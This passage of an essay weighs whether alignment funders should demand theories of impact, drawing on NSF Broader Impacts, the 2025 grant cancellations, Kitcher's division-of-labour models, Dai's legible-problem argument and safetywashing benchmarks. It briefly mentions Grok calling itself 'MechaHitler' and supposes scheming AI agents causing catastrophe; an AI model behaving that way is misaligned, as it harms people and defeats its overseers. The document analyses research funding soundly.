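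For the same reason, she loses more when she misjudges the answer. Suppose she reverses the weights in the earlier example, so impact counts for 80% and merit for 20%. Her winning projects now score 1.23 standard deviations above average on impact but only 0.31 on merit. If the impact score has a correlation of 0.3 with real impact, she gains about 0.37 standard deviations of real impact, four times as much as with the lighter weight. If the score reflects only writing skill, she gains no impact and loses three quarters of the scientific quality she could have had, whereas NSF would have lost almost none by using an uninformative impact statement.

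The temptation to exaggerate is probably stronger in alignment too. British academics embellished impact plans that were unlikely to decide whether they got the money, and applicants whose whole case rests on a theory of impact have more to gain. But alignment reviewers are better placed to object to exaggerated claims. A chemist on an NSF panel has no special knowledge of school outreach or national competitiveness, whereas an alignment funder's reviewers may spend most of their working lives thinking about how AI could go wrong, though they still can't check the later steps in a theory of impact.

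Some of the trouble with Broader Impacts also came from its breadth, which alignment funders can avoid. NSF applicants could satisfy the criterion with activities unrelated to their findings, so reviewers had to compare things that had no common measure. An alignment funder asks every applicant about the same outcome. MATS's scoring scheme probably gave its scholars a clearer idea of what to write than most NSF applicants had. But NSF's eight examples show that applicants can come to treat a funder's guidance as a list of options to pick from, and scholars who know they earn points for admitting a weak link may learn to choose a harmless one.

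The British approach of judging impact afterwards transfers least well to alignment research, because nobody can document a catastrophe that didn't happen. Alignment funders can only check the earlier steps in a theory of impact, such as whether a project produced the tools or findings it promised and whether any AI developer used them. A funder who has kept old applications could have people who don't know how the projects turned out score their theories of impact, then check whether the high-scoring projects achieved these steps more often. Neither NSF nor the British councils published a comparison of this kind for their own impact statements, although they had far more applications.

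## Whether impact criteria push researchers toward the same agendas

A funder who checked her old applications might find that the projects with high-scoring theories of impact had succeeded, but she could still be spending her money badly. If she funds twenty projects that all train probes to detect deception, the twentieth may add almost nothing, however good its theory is. She won't notice this if she scores applications one at a time.

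Critics fear that impact requirements cause pile-ups like this. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. An established agenda comes with a published theory of impact, which an applicant can adapt in an afternoon. Someone with a new agenda has to write her own.
2. Reviewers have seen the established theory before and no longer question every step, so they accept it more easily.
3. Applicants look at which projects got money and propose similar ones.
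4. Some of the successful applicants become mentors and reviewers, and the agenda becomes more familiar still.

There is some evidence for parts of this cycle. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy supplied most of the theory for the 21 areas it listed and acknowledged favouring areas its evaluators knew. NSF applicants treated eight examples as the only acceptable answers. But nobody has shown that the whole cycle occurs in alignment, and an agenda can grow large for other reasons. The agenda that Arb Research estimates has more than 500 staff covers training methods that AI companies use in their products, so it would probably be large even if no funder had asked about impact.

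The complaint also combines three different effects:

- *A preference for legible problems.* Funders favour dangers that outsiders already understand.
- *A preference for familiar methods.* Funders favour ways of working that they have seen before, whatever the problem.
- *Crowding.* So many researchers join an agenda that each adds little.

A team that used a very strange method to address a well-understood danger could be disadvantaged only by reviewers' preference for familiar methods. Researchers can crowd into the same agenda even without bias, if every reviewer correctly judges it the most promising.

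### How reviewers and readers treat novel work

The most relevant experiment on unfamiliar ideas comes from medicine. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran it within a real grant competition for research on hormonal diseases at an American medical school. In the  experiment, 142 of the school's researchers each scored about 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them. They rated each proposal from 1 to 10 for its "impact on disease care, patients, or research", which was in effect an impact criterion.

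A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. Novel proposals got lower scores, mostly because reviewers marked down the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty tended to raise the score. An applicant who learned from these results would propose a small variation on established work, much as the critics fear.

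However, Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, so they had to adjust for differences in topic, the author's publication record and the proposal's format. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. After these adjustments, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Without adjustments for the proposals' characteristics, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. They had good reasons to adjust, but the result depends heavily on whether they did it correctly. They also conceded that very novel ideas might really be worse on average.

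The part of the experiment that Boudreau and colleagues did randomize gives critics less support. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about a point between the most distant and the closest. Boudreau and colleagues suggested that experts see more of a proposal's flaws. If alignment reviewers behave the same way, interpretability researchers will give interpretability proposals the lowest scores, which would make researchers less likely to converge on the same agendas. But Boudreau and colleagues also cite a study by Danielle Li in which proposals that cited members of a review committee at the National Institutes of Health were more likely to win. Those reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together. Li's study may be more relevant to alignment, a small field where reviewers often know the applicants.

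Novel work also takes longer to gain recognition after publication. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined 1,056,936 papers from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they scored it higher if those journals had little in common. Only 11% of the papers were novel. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

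In a study published in 2017, Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field over 14 years. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel one has only about a 1.4% chance. Highly novel papers were less likely to be top-cited during their first three years, and moderately novel papers did significantly better only when Wang and colleagues counted at least nine years of citations. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) were 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

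A funder who judges researchers by their recent citations would undervalue some of the most original ones, because other scientists may not have noticed their work yet. But this is a criticism of citation counts, and a funder who stopped asking for theories of impact might well rely on citation counts instead. A written theory could even help a novel project by giving reviewers a reason to fund it before other scientists notice it.

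Neither study tests an impact requirement in alignment. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers all rated impact, so nobody knows whether they would have rated novel proposals higher if asked only about scientific merit. Wang and colleagues counted citations to published papers, which leaves out projects that never got funding. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same alignment proposals, include the theories of impact for only one group, and compare how many different agendas each group chose to fund.

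### Problems that are holding back deployment

Even if reviewers treated every method fairly, they might still prefer problems that everyone understands. In November 2025 Wei Dai argued that solving such problems can do harm. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a system's deployment while it looks unsolved. If a problem is obscure, or falls in a common blind spot, they may go ahead anyway. His argument is:

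1. Leaders will probably hold back a powerful AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
2. Solving that problem removes their reason to wait, so they deploy sooner.
3. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems that leaders can't see.
4. Some of those unseen problems could cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore, solving legible problems has low or even negative value.

Dai compares work on legible problems, the ones leaders can see, to capabilities research because both bring deployment closer. He recommends making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. He also thinks funders and researchers are more likely to overlook the problems that leaders can't see. If he is right, funders who insist on a legible theory of impact will tend to fund the work most likely to backfire.

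The most common objection in the comments was to the first premise. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to make companies deploy systems despite a known risk of catastrophe. If leaders won't wait for known problems to be solved before deploying, then solving those problems is useful.

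In an invented example, whether a researcher should solve a legible problem depends on how leaders would act if it stayed unsolved. Suppose that one illegible problem also matters, and that solving it takes 10 years on average, with an exponentially distributed delay. If the researcher solves the legible problem now, leaders will deploy in 5 years, and there is a 39% chance that someone will solve the illegible problem by then. If she doesn't, cautious leaders will wait 8 years for someone else to solve the legible problem, which raises the chance of a safe deployment to 55%, but reckless leaders will deploy in 5 years anyway and cause a disaster. She should leave the legible problem alone only if she is more than 71% confident that the leaders are cautious.

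Some legible problems don't delay deployment. Dai thought of his argument while trying to understand why he was unhappy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because of weaknesses in its model spec, the document that sets out how the model should behave. In the commenter's view, without Carlsmith the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Replying to a similar objection from another reader, Dai said his argument could be restated for problems "that are actually likely to gate deployment". This version is more plausible, but it no longer counts against every project that a funder can easily understand.

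The commenter who defended Carlsmith's work also argued that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate them on real models and test solutions. If so, the most valuable time to work on a danger may be just after everyone notices it. Dai had already considered the objection, which he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may need to practise on legible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can solve harder ones. Dai answered that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

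A funder who wanted to follow Dai's advice would have trouble telling an important illegible problem from a worthless one. Dai at first declined to give examples because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal, but he later published a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years. One commenter feared that the post would draw scarce talent from urgent problems into "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai's own recommendation partly avoids this difficulty. A researcher who proposes to make an obscure danger understandable has a theory of impact that a funder can check by later asking whether company leaders understand the danger.

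Dai's argument is also about impact, because it traces how a project affects when companies deploy AI and how much time that leaves. A funder who accepts it should ask applicants for a more complete theory of impact, including what a company would do if the project succeeded.

### Two agendas and ten researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) explained how sensible people can all end up choosing the same method. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that an individual chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Since all the chemists are rational, they all use X-rays, and they still have not solved the problem because only guesswork would have worked. The community would have done better to assign a few people to the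 less promising method.

His mathematics also applies to an invented example from alignment. Ten researchers choose between two agendas, and success on either would be enough. The first agenda succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ) if n researchers work on it, and the second with probability 0.2(1 − 0.7ⁿ) if n work on it. Each new researcher therefore closes 30% of the gap between an agenda's current chance of success and its upper limit, which is 50% for the first and 20% for the second. The two successes are independent, so the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of success.

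| Researchers on the first agenda | Researchers on the second agenda | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 51.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 52.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 52.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 51.3% |

A reviewer who asks only which agenda is more promising will send all ten researchers to the first, but the best split is seven on the first and three on the second. If nine people already work on the first agenda, a tenth would raise the overall chance of success by 0.6 percentage points by joining them, or by 3.1 points by working on the second. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, and under that assumption the best split would be six and four.

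An agenda can be worth working on even if it will probably fail. In this example, the second agenda would still be worth one researcher if its chance of success could never exceed 4%. But this result depends on each additional researcher adding much less to the first agenda than the one before. If each new researcher closed only 5% of the gap instead of 30%, it would be best to put all ten on the first agenda, for a 20.1% chance of success. Many alignment agendas have only a few people working on them, so a funder should find out whether more researchers would still help a popular agenda before she discourages anyone from joining it.

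Kitcher also cited the history of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought science was better off for their stubbornness, even if they were being unreasonable. This is another famous success, but his argument doesn't depend on stubborn minorities often being right.

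Kitcher claimed that selfish researchers might divide the work better than high-minded ones. Suppose the agendas in the example carry equal prizes, and everyone working on a successful agenda has the same chance of winning its prize. If all ten researchers work on the first agenda, each has a 4.9% chance of a prize. Someone who moves to the second has a 6% chance, so one person moves. Nobody else would gain by following, and the overall chance of success rises to 51.1%. Michael Strevens similarly argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science's custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps spread researchers efficiently across programmes.

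Alignment researchers compete for credit, so some may avoid crowded topics. But they get credit for papers and discoveries, not for preventing catastrophes, so this incentive may spread them across publishable topics without spreading them across the agendas most likely to reduce risk.

### Counting the value of one more researcher

Defenders of impact requirements can accept Kitcher's analysis and reply that it applies only to a crude theory of impact. The researchers in the example asked which agenda was more promising, when they should have asked how much one more person would add to each.

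If the ten arrive one at a time and each goes where she adds most, the first four join the first agenda and the fifth joins the second. They end up split seven and three, the best possible arrangement. So the crowding argument works against a funder who scores each theory as if nobody else were working on the problem, but not against one who asks what the applicant would add to existing work. The Google DeepMind team reasoned in the second way when it addressed its advice to the marginal researcher. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* noted that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have long considered whether someone else would do the same work anyway.

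Kitcher anticipated this reply. He considered defining a rational researcher as one who chooses whatever gives her community the best chance of finding the answer, but noted that this altruistic ideal was rather different from what philosophers usually meant by rationality. The ideal fits alignment better, because a theory of impact is supposed to describe how research affects the world, regardless of who gets the credit.

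In practice, though, researchers often don't know what everyone else is doing. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, considered this a major limitation of models like Kitcher's. Suppose four people are already on the first agenda when six newcomers read the same survey of the field. Each correctly concludes that the next person should join the second agenda. If all six join it at once, the chance of success is 48.9%, hardly better than if everyone had joined the first. To prevent this, an applicant would need to know the other five's plans. She can't learn them by thinking harder about her own project, but a funder who had all six applications could tell her.

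Sharing more information can also lead people to agree too soon. Weisberg describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists test two hypotheses and share their results. Scientists who heard only from their neighbours in a ring settled on the truth more often than scientists who all heard from each other. But among groups of ten that did find the truth, the fully connected ones found it about five times as fast. If very capable AI will arrive soon, alignment researchers might reasonably accept more mistakes in return for that speed.

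A field may also benefit from different kinds of researcher. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated "followers", who build on approaches that others have found successful, and "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried. They concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many research domains, partly because mavericks stimulate followers to produce more. A funder could therefore welcome some imitation, provided that her requirement didn't screen out mavericks. However, these results come from simulated scientists and don't show what mixture alignment needs.

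Disagreement about impact also spreads researchers across agendas. Ngo and Shah would send the next researcher to different agendas, and if both had money to give, each agenda would get a researcher. This effect is weaker when a few funders with similar opinions control most of the money.

Asking what one more researcher would add can also mislead when an agenda needs several people before it can achieve anything. Suppose the second agenda has no chance with fewer than three researchers but is otherwise unchanged. The best split is still seven researchers on the first agenda and three on the second. Yet no individual can honestly claim that she would add anything by joining the second agenda alone, so all ten choose the first and the chance of success falls back to 48.6%. Kitcher found a similar problem for his prize-seekers, and his solution was a laboratory director who could move several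 people at once. A funder can do the same by paying for three researchers together and judging what the group would add to her whole portfolio.

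## How impact criteria give funders leverage

A funder who can move several researchers onto a neglected agenda at once can also move them off it. She would have that power even if she didn't require a theory of impact, because she can refuse anyone money without giving a reason. Critics who say that impact requirements make funders too powerful therefore need to show what power these requirements add.

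Impact criteria also let funders decide which justifications count based on their own view of the future. A reviewer who judges only scientific merit asks whether a method will work, but a reviewer who judges impact must also decide how AI is likely to go wrong. For example, a funder might think there is a 30% chance that scheming AI agents will cause a catastrophe, and a 3% chance that institutions will cause one by handing their decisions to AI and forgetting how to take them back. One applicant could cut the risk from scheming by a thousandth, and another could cut the risk from institutions by five thousandths. The funder expects the work on scheming to lower the total risk by 0.03 percentage points and the work on institutions to lower it by 0.015, so she funds the work on scheming. If the second applicant reverses the two probabilities, she expects her own project to reduce the total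 risk by fifty times as much as the work on scheming.

A funder and an applicant could agree about every experiment and still disagree about the grant because they judge the danger differently. The funder isn't being unfair by relying on her own estimates, since the decision has to rest on somebody's. But applicants who need the grant will learn to describe their work in her terms. She then reads fifty applications that start from her own view of the danger, and may take them as evidence that the field shares it.

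The requirement also creates a written record, which stays on file after the people who asked for it have left. Their successors can judge an application by standards the applicant had never heard of, as happened to American scientists in 2025.

### How few funders there are

A funder's view of the future matters less if applicants can turn to other funders who disagree with it. Alignment researchers have few funders to choose from. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million (about $20 million) fund. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, at about $40 million, was at least as large as that fund and the main track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round combined.

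The comparison is rough because the programmes cover different periods and it leaves out Schmidt Sciences and the smaller funds. AI companies also employ many alignment researchers directly and don't publish comparable budgets, so outsiders can't work out any one funder's share of total spending on alignment research. The funders aren't entirely independent, since Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services all backed the Alignment Project. An applicant who tries several programmes may therefore encounter the same opinions more than once.

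Calls for proposals differ in how much room they leave for disagreement. An applicant who rejected the account of the danger in Open Philanthropy's call could dispute it in her expression of interest, or she could use it without mentioning that she disagreed. Schmidt Sciences' scientific objectives require less agreement about the future, though the funder still chose them.

### When a large funder changes its mind

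Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, the institute behind much of agent foundations, show how much can depend on a few judgements. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 for a year and said it had strong reservations about the research, which its technical advisers had reviewed. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. It said this was partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's new work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. It also thought the field had grown enough that a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others.

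A funder should change its mind when it gets new evidence, and Open Philanthropy published its reasons, which is more than most funders do. But one reviewer's opinion of a line of work would have mattered less in a field with more large funders.

Funders can also stop funding an area without finding fault with anyone's theory of impact. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, withdrew from several smaller causes, including work on the welfare of digital minds. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its founders, explained that supporting a cause drew on his attention and reputation as well as his money. Abolishing impact requirements would not stop funders from withdrawing for reasons like these.

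### Sentences written for Congress

The US National Science Foundation is the clearest example of a written record being kept after it stopped serving its purpose. One of the goals Congress set for the agency's Broader Impacts criterion, greater participation by women and underrepresented groups, fits almost any project. A chemist can promise to recruit students from a nearby college regardless of what she studies.

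In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz published a report accusing NSF of funding "neo-Marxist" research and research that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Carr and Manto's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage* describes how the committee staff behind the report searched more than 32,000 project descriptions for 699 words and phrases, including "female", "disability", "socioeconomic" and "climate change". The search found 3,483 grants worth more than $2 billion, all awarded between January 2021 and April 2024. The staff individually reviewed the grants over $1 million.

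Darren Lipomi, a chemical engineer whose grant was on Senator Ted Cruz's list, was developing a device to help throat cancer patients recover from radiation therapy, and had mentioned recruiting a diverse group of participants. Another listed grant had helped schoolchildren broadcast a solar eclipse, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science includes self-driving cars and solar eclipses* (2025). Joshua Weitz, a biologist quoted there, thought many unrelated projects were on the list because the researchers had written about broadening participation, as Congress wanted.

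A rebuttal by House Science Committee Democrats found grants on the list that concerned biodiversity or "female" leopard seals. The Democrats had an interest in making the list look foolish, but the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* took a random sample and concluded that most of the grants did not fit the label. More importantly, the Democrats complained that Cruz's staff had not separated grants whose subject was diversity from grants that mentioned it only as a broader impact. The list therefore doesn't show how many scientists got into trouble solely by answering NSF's question.

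Cruz told Carr and Manto that the Biden administration had diverted money from needed research by imposing DEI requirements on nearly everything. He also thought a project should continue if its DEI parts could reasonably be removed and the rest was worthwhile.

### The cancellations of April 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, NSF announced new priorities and began cancelling grants. Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, reported that broader-impact activities now had to "create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and must not favour some groups at the expense of others. NSF also stopped giving priority to research on misinformation. It told grantees that their awards no longer served its priorities and that they could not appeal. Cruz had suggested removing the offending part of a grant and keeping the rest, but NSF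 did not offer grantees that option.

Thimons (2025) analysed 1,041 NSF grant cancellations from April, worth $613 million, in *Tidy Tuesday*. Almost all came on two days, with 388 on 18 April and 651 a week later. By early June, NSF's public list of cancellations had grown to nearly 1,700.

One of the cancelled grants would have paid three postdoctoral researchers at George Mason University to study how to interest students in quantum technology, a field the administration considered important. The lab had to lay off all three before they started. The project's leader, Jessica Rosenberg, said in *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (Zhang, 2025) that the grant was probably flagged because the proposal discussed bringing in underrepresented groups. Her explanation is a guess, since NSF didn't give grantees specific reasons.

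The impact criterion made less difference for many other grants, because participation was the subject of the research. NSF's directorate for science education lost 416 of the 1,041 grants and a little over half of the money. Of the nearly 1,700 titles on NSF's later list, 238 contained "equity" or "equitable". An administration that opposed such work would have found it easily even without the Broader Impacts criterion. If Rosenberg is right about her grant, the criterion harmed people like her by giving them a reason to use the same words in proposals about other subjects.

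### How much the Senate list explains

Of the 1,041 cancelled grants, 469 (45%) were on Cruz's list. That is a substantial overlap, given how many grants overall were not on the list.

| | On the Senate list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Grants searched | 3,483 | about 28,500 |
| Grants cancelled in April 2025 | 469 | 572 |
| Share cancelled | 13.5% | 2.0% |

A grant on the list was nearly seven times as likely to be cancelled as one that Cruz's staff had searched and passed over. The true ratio could be higher, because some of the 572 began after April 2024, too late to be on the list. It could also be lower if the listed grants tended to run longer, because more of them would still have been active in April 2025 and NSF can't cancel a grant that has ended. The figures come from a list of cancellations that NSF employees compiled informally because, according to The Hechinger Report,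 neither the agency nor the administration had supplied one.

Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show that the list caused the cancellations. NSF didn't just carry out Cruz's instructions, since 86% of the listed grants survived April or had already ended, and more than half of the cancelled ones weren't on the list. President Trump had ordered agencies to end DEI programmes in January, and the staff who compiled the list were looking for much the same thing as the officials who cancelled grants. The two groups would therefore have picked many of the same grants even if they had worked separately.

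The evidence that NSF borrowed the vocabulary is better. In February 2025 Michigan Public reported that NSF staff were using parts of the Cruz report's keyword appendix to screen thousands of active grants. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records that NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, later told a court that the agency had found grants to cancel through "keyword searches and analytics". He apparently did not specify whose keywords they were. A researcher could test the connection by checking whether NSF cancelled grants that Cruz's staff had flagged for an irrelevant word more often than similar grants without that word. If it did, it had probably used the list or its keywords.

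### The same charge from both sides

Opponents of the NSF grant cancellations accused the government of using research money to control what scientists say. Minding the Campus' *Federal Judge Upholds NSF Grant Terminations, Bolstering Trump’s Science Agenda* (2025), an opinion piece, made the same complaint about the earlier system. It argued that NSF had used Broader Impacts since the Obama administration to impose DEI views on applicants, and that this was a form of compelled speech because scientists' careers depend on grants.

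The charge is overstated for ordinary grants. Applicants could write about national defence or teacher training instead of diversity, and NSF staff mostly gave the criterion less weight than scientific merit. The charge is better supported for large research centres. Joseph Graves, who helps to lead one, told Carr and Manto that NSF policy had required such centres to include work on diversity.

Both sides describe the same kind of leverage. The goals in the law have not changed, but NSF changed what thousands of applicants write by announcing which of those goals it now preferred. UC Davis' *NSF Update*, a guide for the university's researchers, answers the question "how can I discuss broadening participation and still get funded?" by advising them to design programmes around characteristics that civil rights law doesn't protect, such as income, geography or career stage. A scientist who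 follows this advice may run much the same summer school as before but describe it differently. If the next administration reverses the priorities, her description will again fail to match them.

### What the courts allowed

Researchers and states sued, and judges disagreed about which complaints they could hear. In the most relevant ruling so far, in June 2025, a district judge ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to two overlapping groups of University of California researchers: those who had lost funding because of the orders against DEI, and those who had received only a form letter that didn't explain their own case.

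On appeal, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the order for the first group and reversed it for the second (*Thakur v. Trump*, 2026). They held that a government may start or end a programme as it likes but may not punish particular viewpoints within a programme that continues. They relied on a 1998 Supreme Court case in which performance artists challenged a rule that arts grants should take account of "general standards of decency and respect". The Supreme Court let the rule stand because the artists hadn't shown that anyone had used it against a particular applicant. But it warned that it would see things differently if an agency used subjective criteria to penalize views it disliked.

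The form-letter group lost because the Supreme Court had decided in August 2025 that such disputes over grant money belong in a different court. The result is awkward because researchers who could point to a political motive kept their grants for the time being, while those who got no explanation from the agency did not. The ruling is preliminary and covers only one university system.

Other judges have been less helpful to grantees. A judge in New York refused to make NSF resume payments to sixteen states, Newsday reported. In September 2025, a judge in Washington refused to block the cancellations while physics teachers and other groups sued. She let part of their case proceed in March 2026. Both sides had asked her for a final decision by early September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*.

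On 17 July 2026, a judge in Massachusetts made a broader decision, holding that federal agencies may not end a grant because of priorities they adopted after awarding it (Hontos, Gillespie and Ashley, 2026, *Court Declares Unlawful Federal Grant Terminations*). The rules require an agency to state a programme's goals in advance, and a grant recipient can't agree to goals that the agency hasn't yet chosen. The court restored no grants, the government can appeal, and the White House budget office has proposed new rules that could change the result. Agencies can also still adopt new priorities for future grants.

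The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private foundation may drop a researcher for her opinions unless their grant agreement forbids it. An alignment researcher might write in her theory of impact that her work would help governments decide when to halt the training of a dangerous model. If her funder later decided that any halt would be a mistake, it could refuse to renew her grant because of that sentence, even if her experiments had gone well.

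### Australia's national interest test

Australia's education minister could veto grants recommended by the Australian Research Council even before the government introduced an impact criterion. In October 2018 it emerged that Simon Birmingham, as minister, had secretly rejected 11 humanities projects worth A$4.2 million. His successor, Dan Tehan, responded by introducing a national interest test, which required applicants to explain in plain language how their research would benefit Australians. He also promised to announce any future vetoes.

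On 24 December 2021 the acting minister, Stuart Robert, rejected six more humanities projects that had passed peer review, saying they did not offer value for taxpayers' money or contribute to the national interest. Ministers already had the power to reject projects, but the national interest test gave him a respectable way to justify using it. Applicants couldn't easily show that he had applied the test wrongly, because it depended on his own judgment of whether, for example, a study of Elizabethan theatre was in the national interest.

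But this time people knew which projects the minister had rejected and why, and could argue about it. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that a board, rather than the minister, approves most grants. Taking away the veto limited ministers' power far more than rewriting the test could have. The earlier secret vetoes also count against the idea that research was safer when applicants didn't have to mention the national interest.

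### What funders use when they have no criteria

Defenders of impact requirements can argue that a funder with more applicants than money has to choose somehow. If she doesn't say what she is looking for, she will probably rely on reputation and people she knows, and a rejected applicant will find a decision made that way much harder to contest than one based on a published criterion.

In the 1990s the scientists Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold went to court to see how Sweden's Medical Research Council had scored fellowship applicants. They found that women needed far more publications than men to get the same competence score. Applicants with a connection to a committee member also scored higher, although that member took no part in scoring them. The council had criteria, so criteria alone don't prevent favouritism. But Wennerås and Wold could only have suspected it if reviewers hadn't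 written down their scores.

The American cases also support the defenders, because in both the written record that exposed researchers to a new administration also gave them grounds to challenge it. The Massachusetts judge could hold agencies to their earlier priorities only because the agencies had stated them. The California judge could find that NSF had probably acted against the wishes of Congress because Congress had put those wishes into law.

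A criterion restrains a funder only if the funder publishes it before people apply, sticks to it for the length of the grant and gives reasons for refusals. It also helps if somebody else can overrule the funder. Alignment funders often publish their criteria in advance, but a researcher they turn down usually has no court or appeals panel, so she must persuade another funder or complain in public. If the funder has written that it wants work on a certain problem, she can at least point out that it rejected hers, but she can't do that if the real reason was that nobody on the committee had heard of her.

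## Whether research drifts when nobody asks about its impact

If a funder stops asking for theories of impact, her researchers still have other reasons to prefer some projects to others. They want jobs, papers, the respect of colleagues and interesting problems. Defenders of impact requirements argue that these motives gradually lead alignment research away from its purpose:

1. Researchers choose projects partly for money, reputation and enjoyment.
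2. The projects that offer the most money, reputation and enjoyment are often not the ones that reduce the risk from AI.
3. Unless somebody keeps asking how the work will reduce risk, researchers will therefore drift toward projects that don't.
4. Requiring a theory of impact prevents much of this drift.

Research can drift without anyone acting in bad faith. A researcher who takes the most natural next step twenty times can end up far from the problem she meant to solve.

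Defenders also don't need theories of impact to be accurate, only more accurate than whatever researchers would otherwise use to choose projects. If the researcher with ten ideas picks the one that scores highest on a measure that has a correlation of r with risk reduction, she can expect it to be 1.54r standard deviations better than average. If she picks the idea that is easiest to publish, and ease of publication has a correlation of 0.1 with risk reduction, she gains 0.15 standard deviations. If she picks the idea with the best theory of impact, she gains 0.46, even if the correlation is only 0.3. And if publishable ideas tend to make AI more dangerous, so that ease of publication has a correlation of −0.2 with risk reduction, picking the easiest one to publish leaves her 0.31 below average, which is worse than choosing at random. Nobody has measured these correlations, so the argument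 depends on examples of drift.

### Three kinds of drift and what would reveal them

- *Drift toward capabilities.* Researchers make AI systems able to do more and describe the result as safety. A sign of this would be a safety score that rises whenever a model becomes more capable, or a safety method that developers adopt mainly because it improves their products.
- *Drift toward prestige.* Researchers choose a topic because people they admire work on it. Reviewers might rate the same proposal more highly under a famous name, or a topic might keep growing for years after its results disappoint.
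- *Drift toward irrelevance.* Researchers solve problems that have no bearing on risk. Their technical scores would improve while nobody could name anything useful that the improvement made possible.

Even clear evidence of drift wouldn't show that an impact requirement prevents it.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The most systematic evidence of drift toward capabilities concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are just the more capable ones. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation,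 and used it as a capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

They oriented every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
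|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | Resist automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

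For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and advertise the rise as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

The choice of formula alone can determine how closely a calibration metric tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which averages squared errors, so lower is better. A model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that gives every answer with 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it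 gets a better score of 0.10 because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

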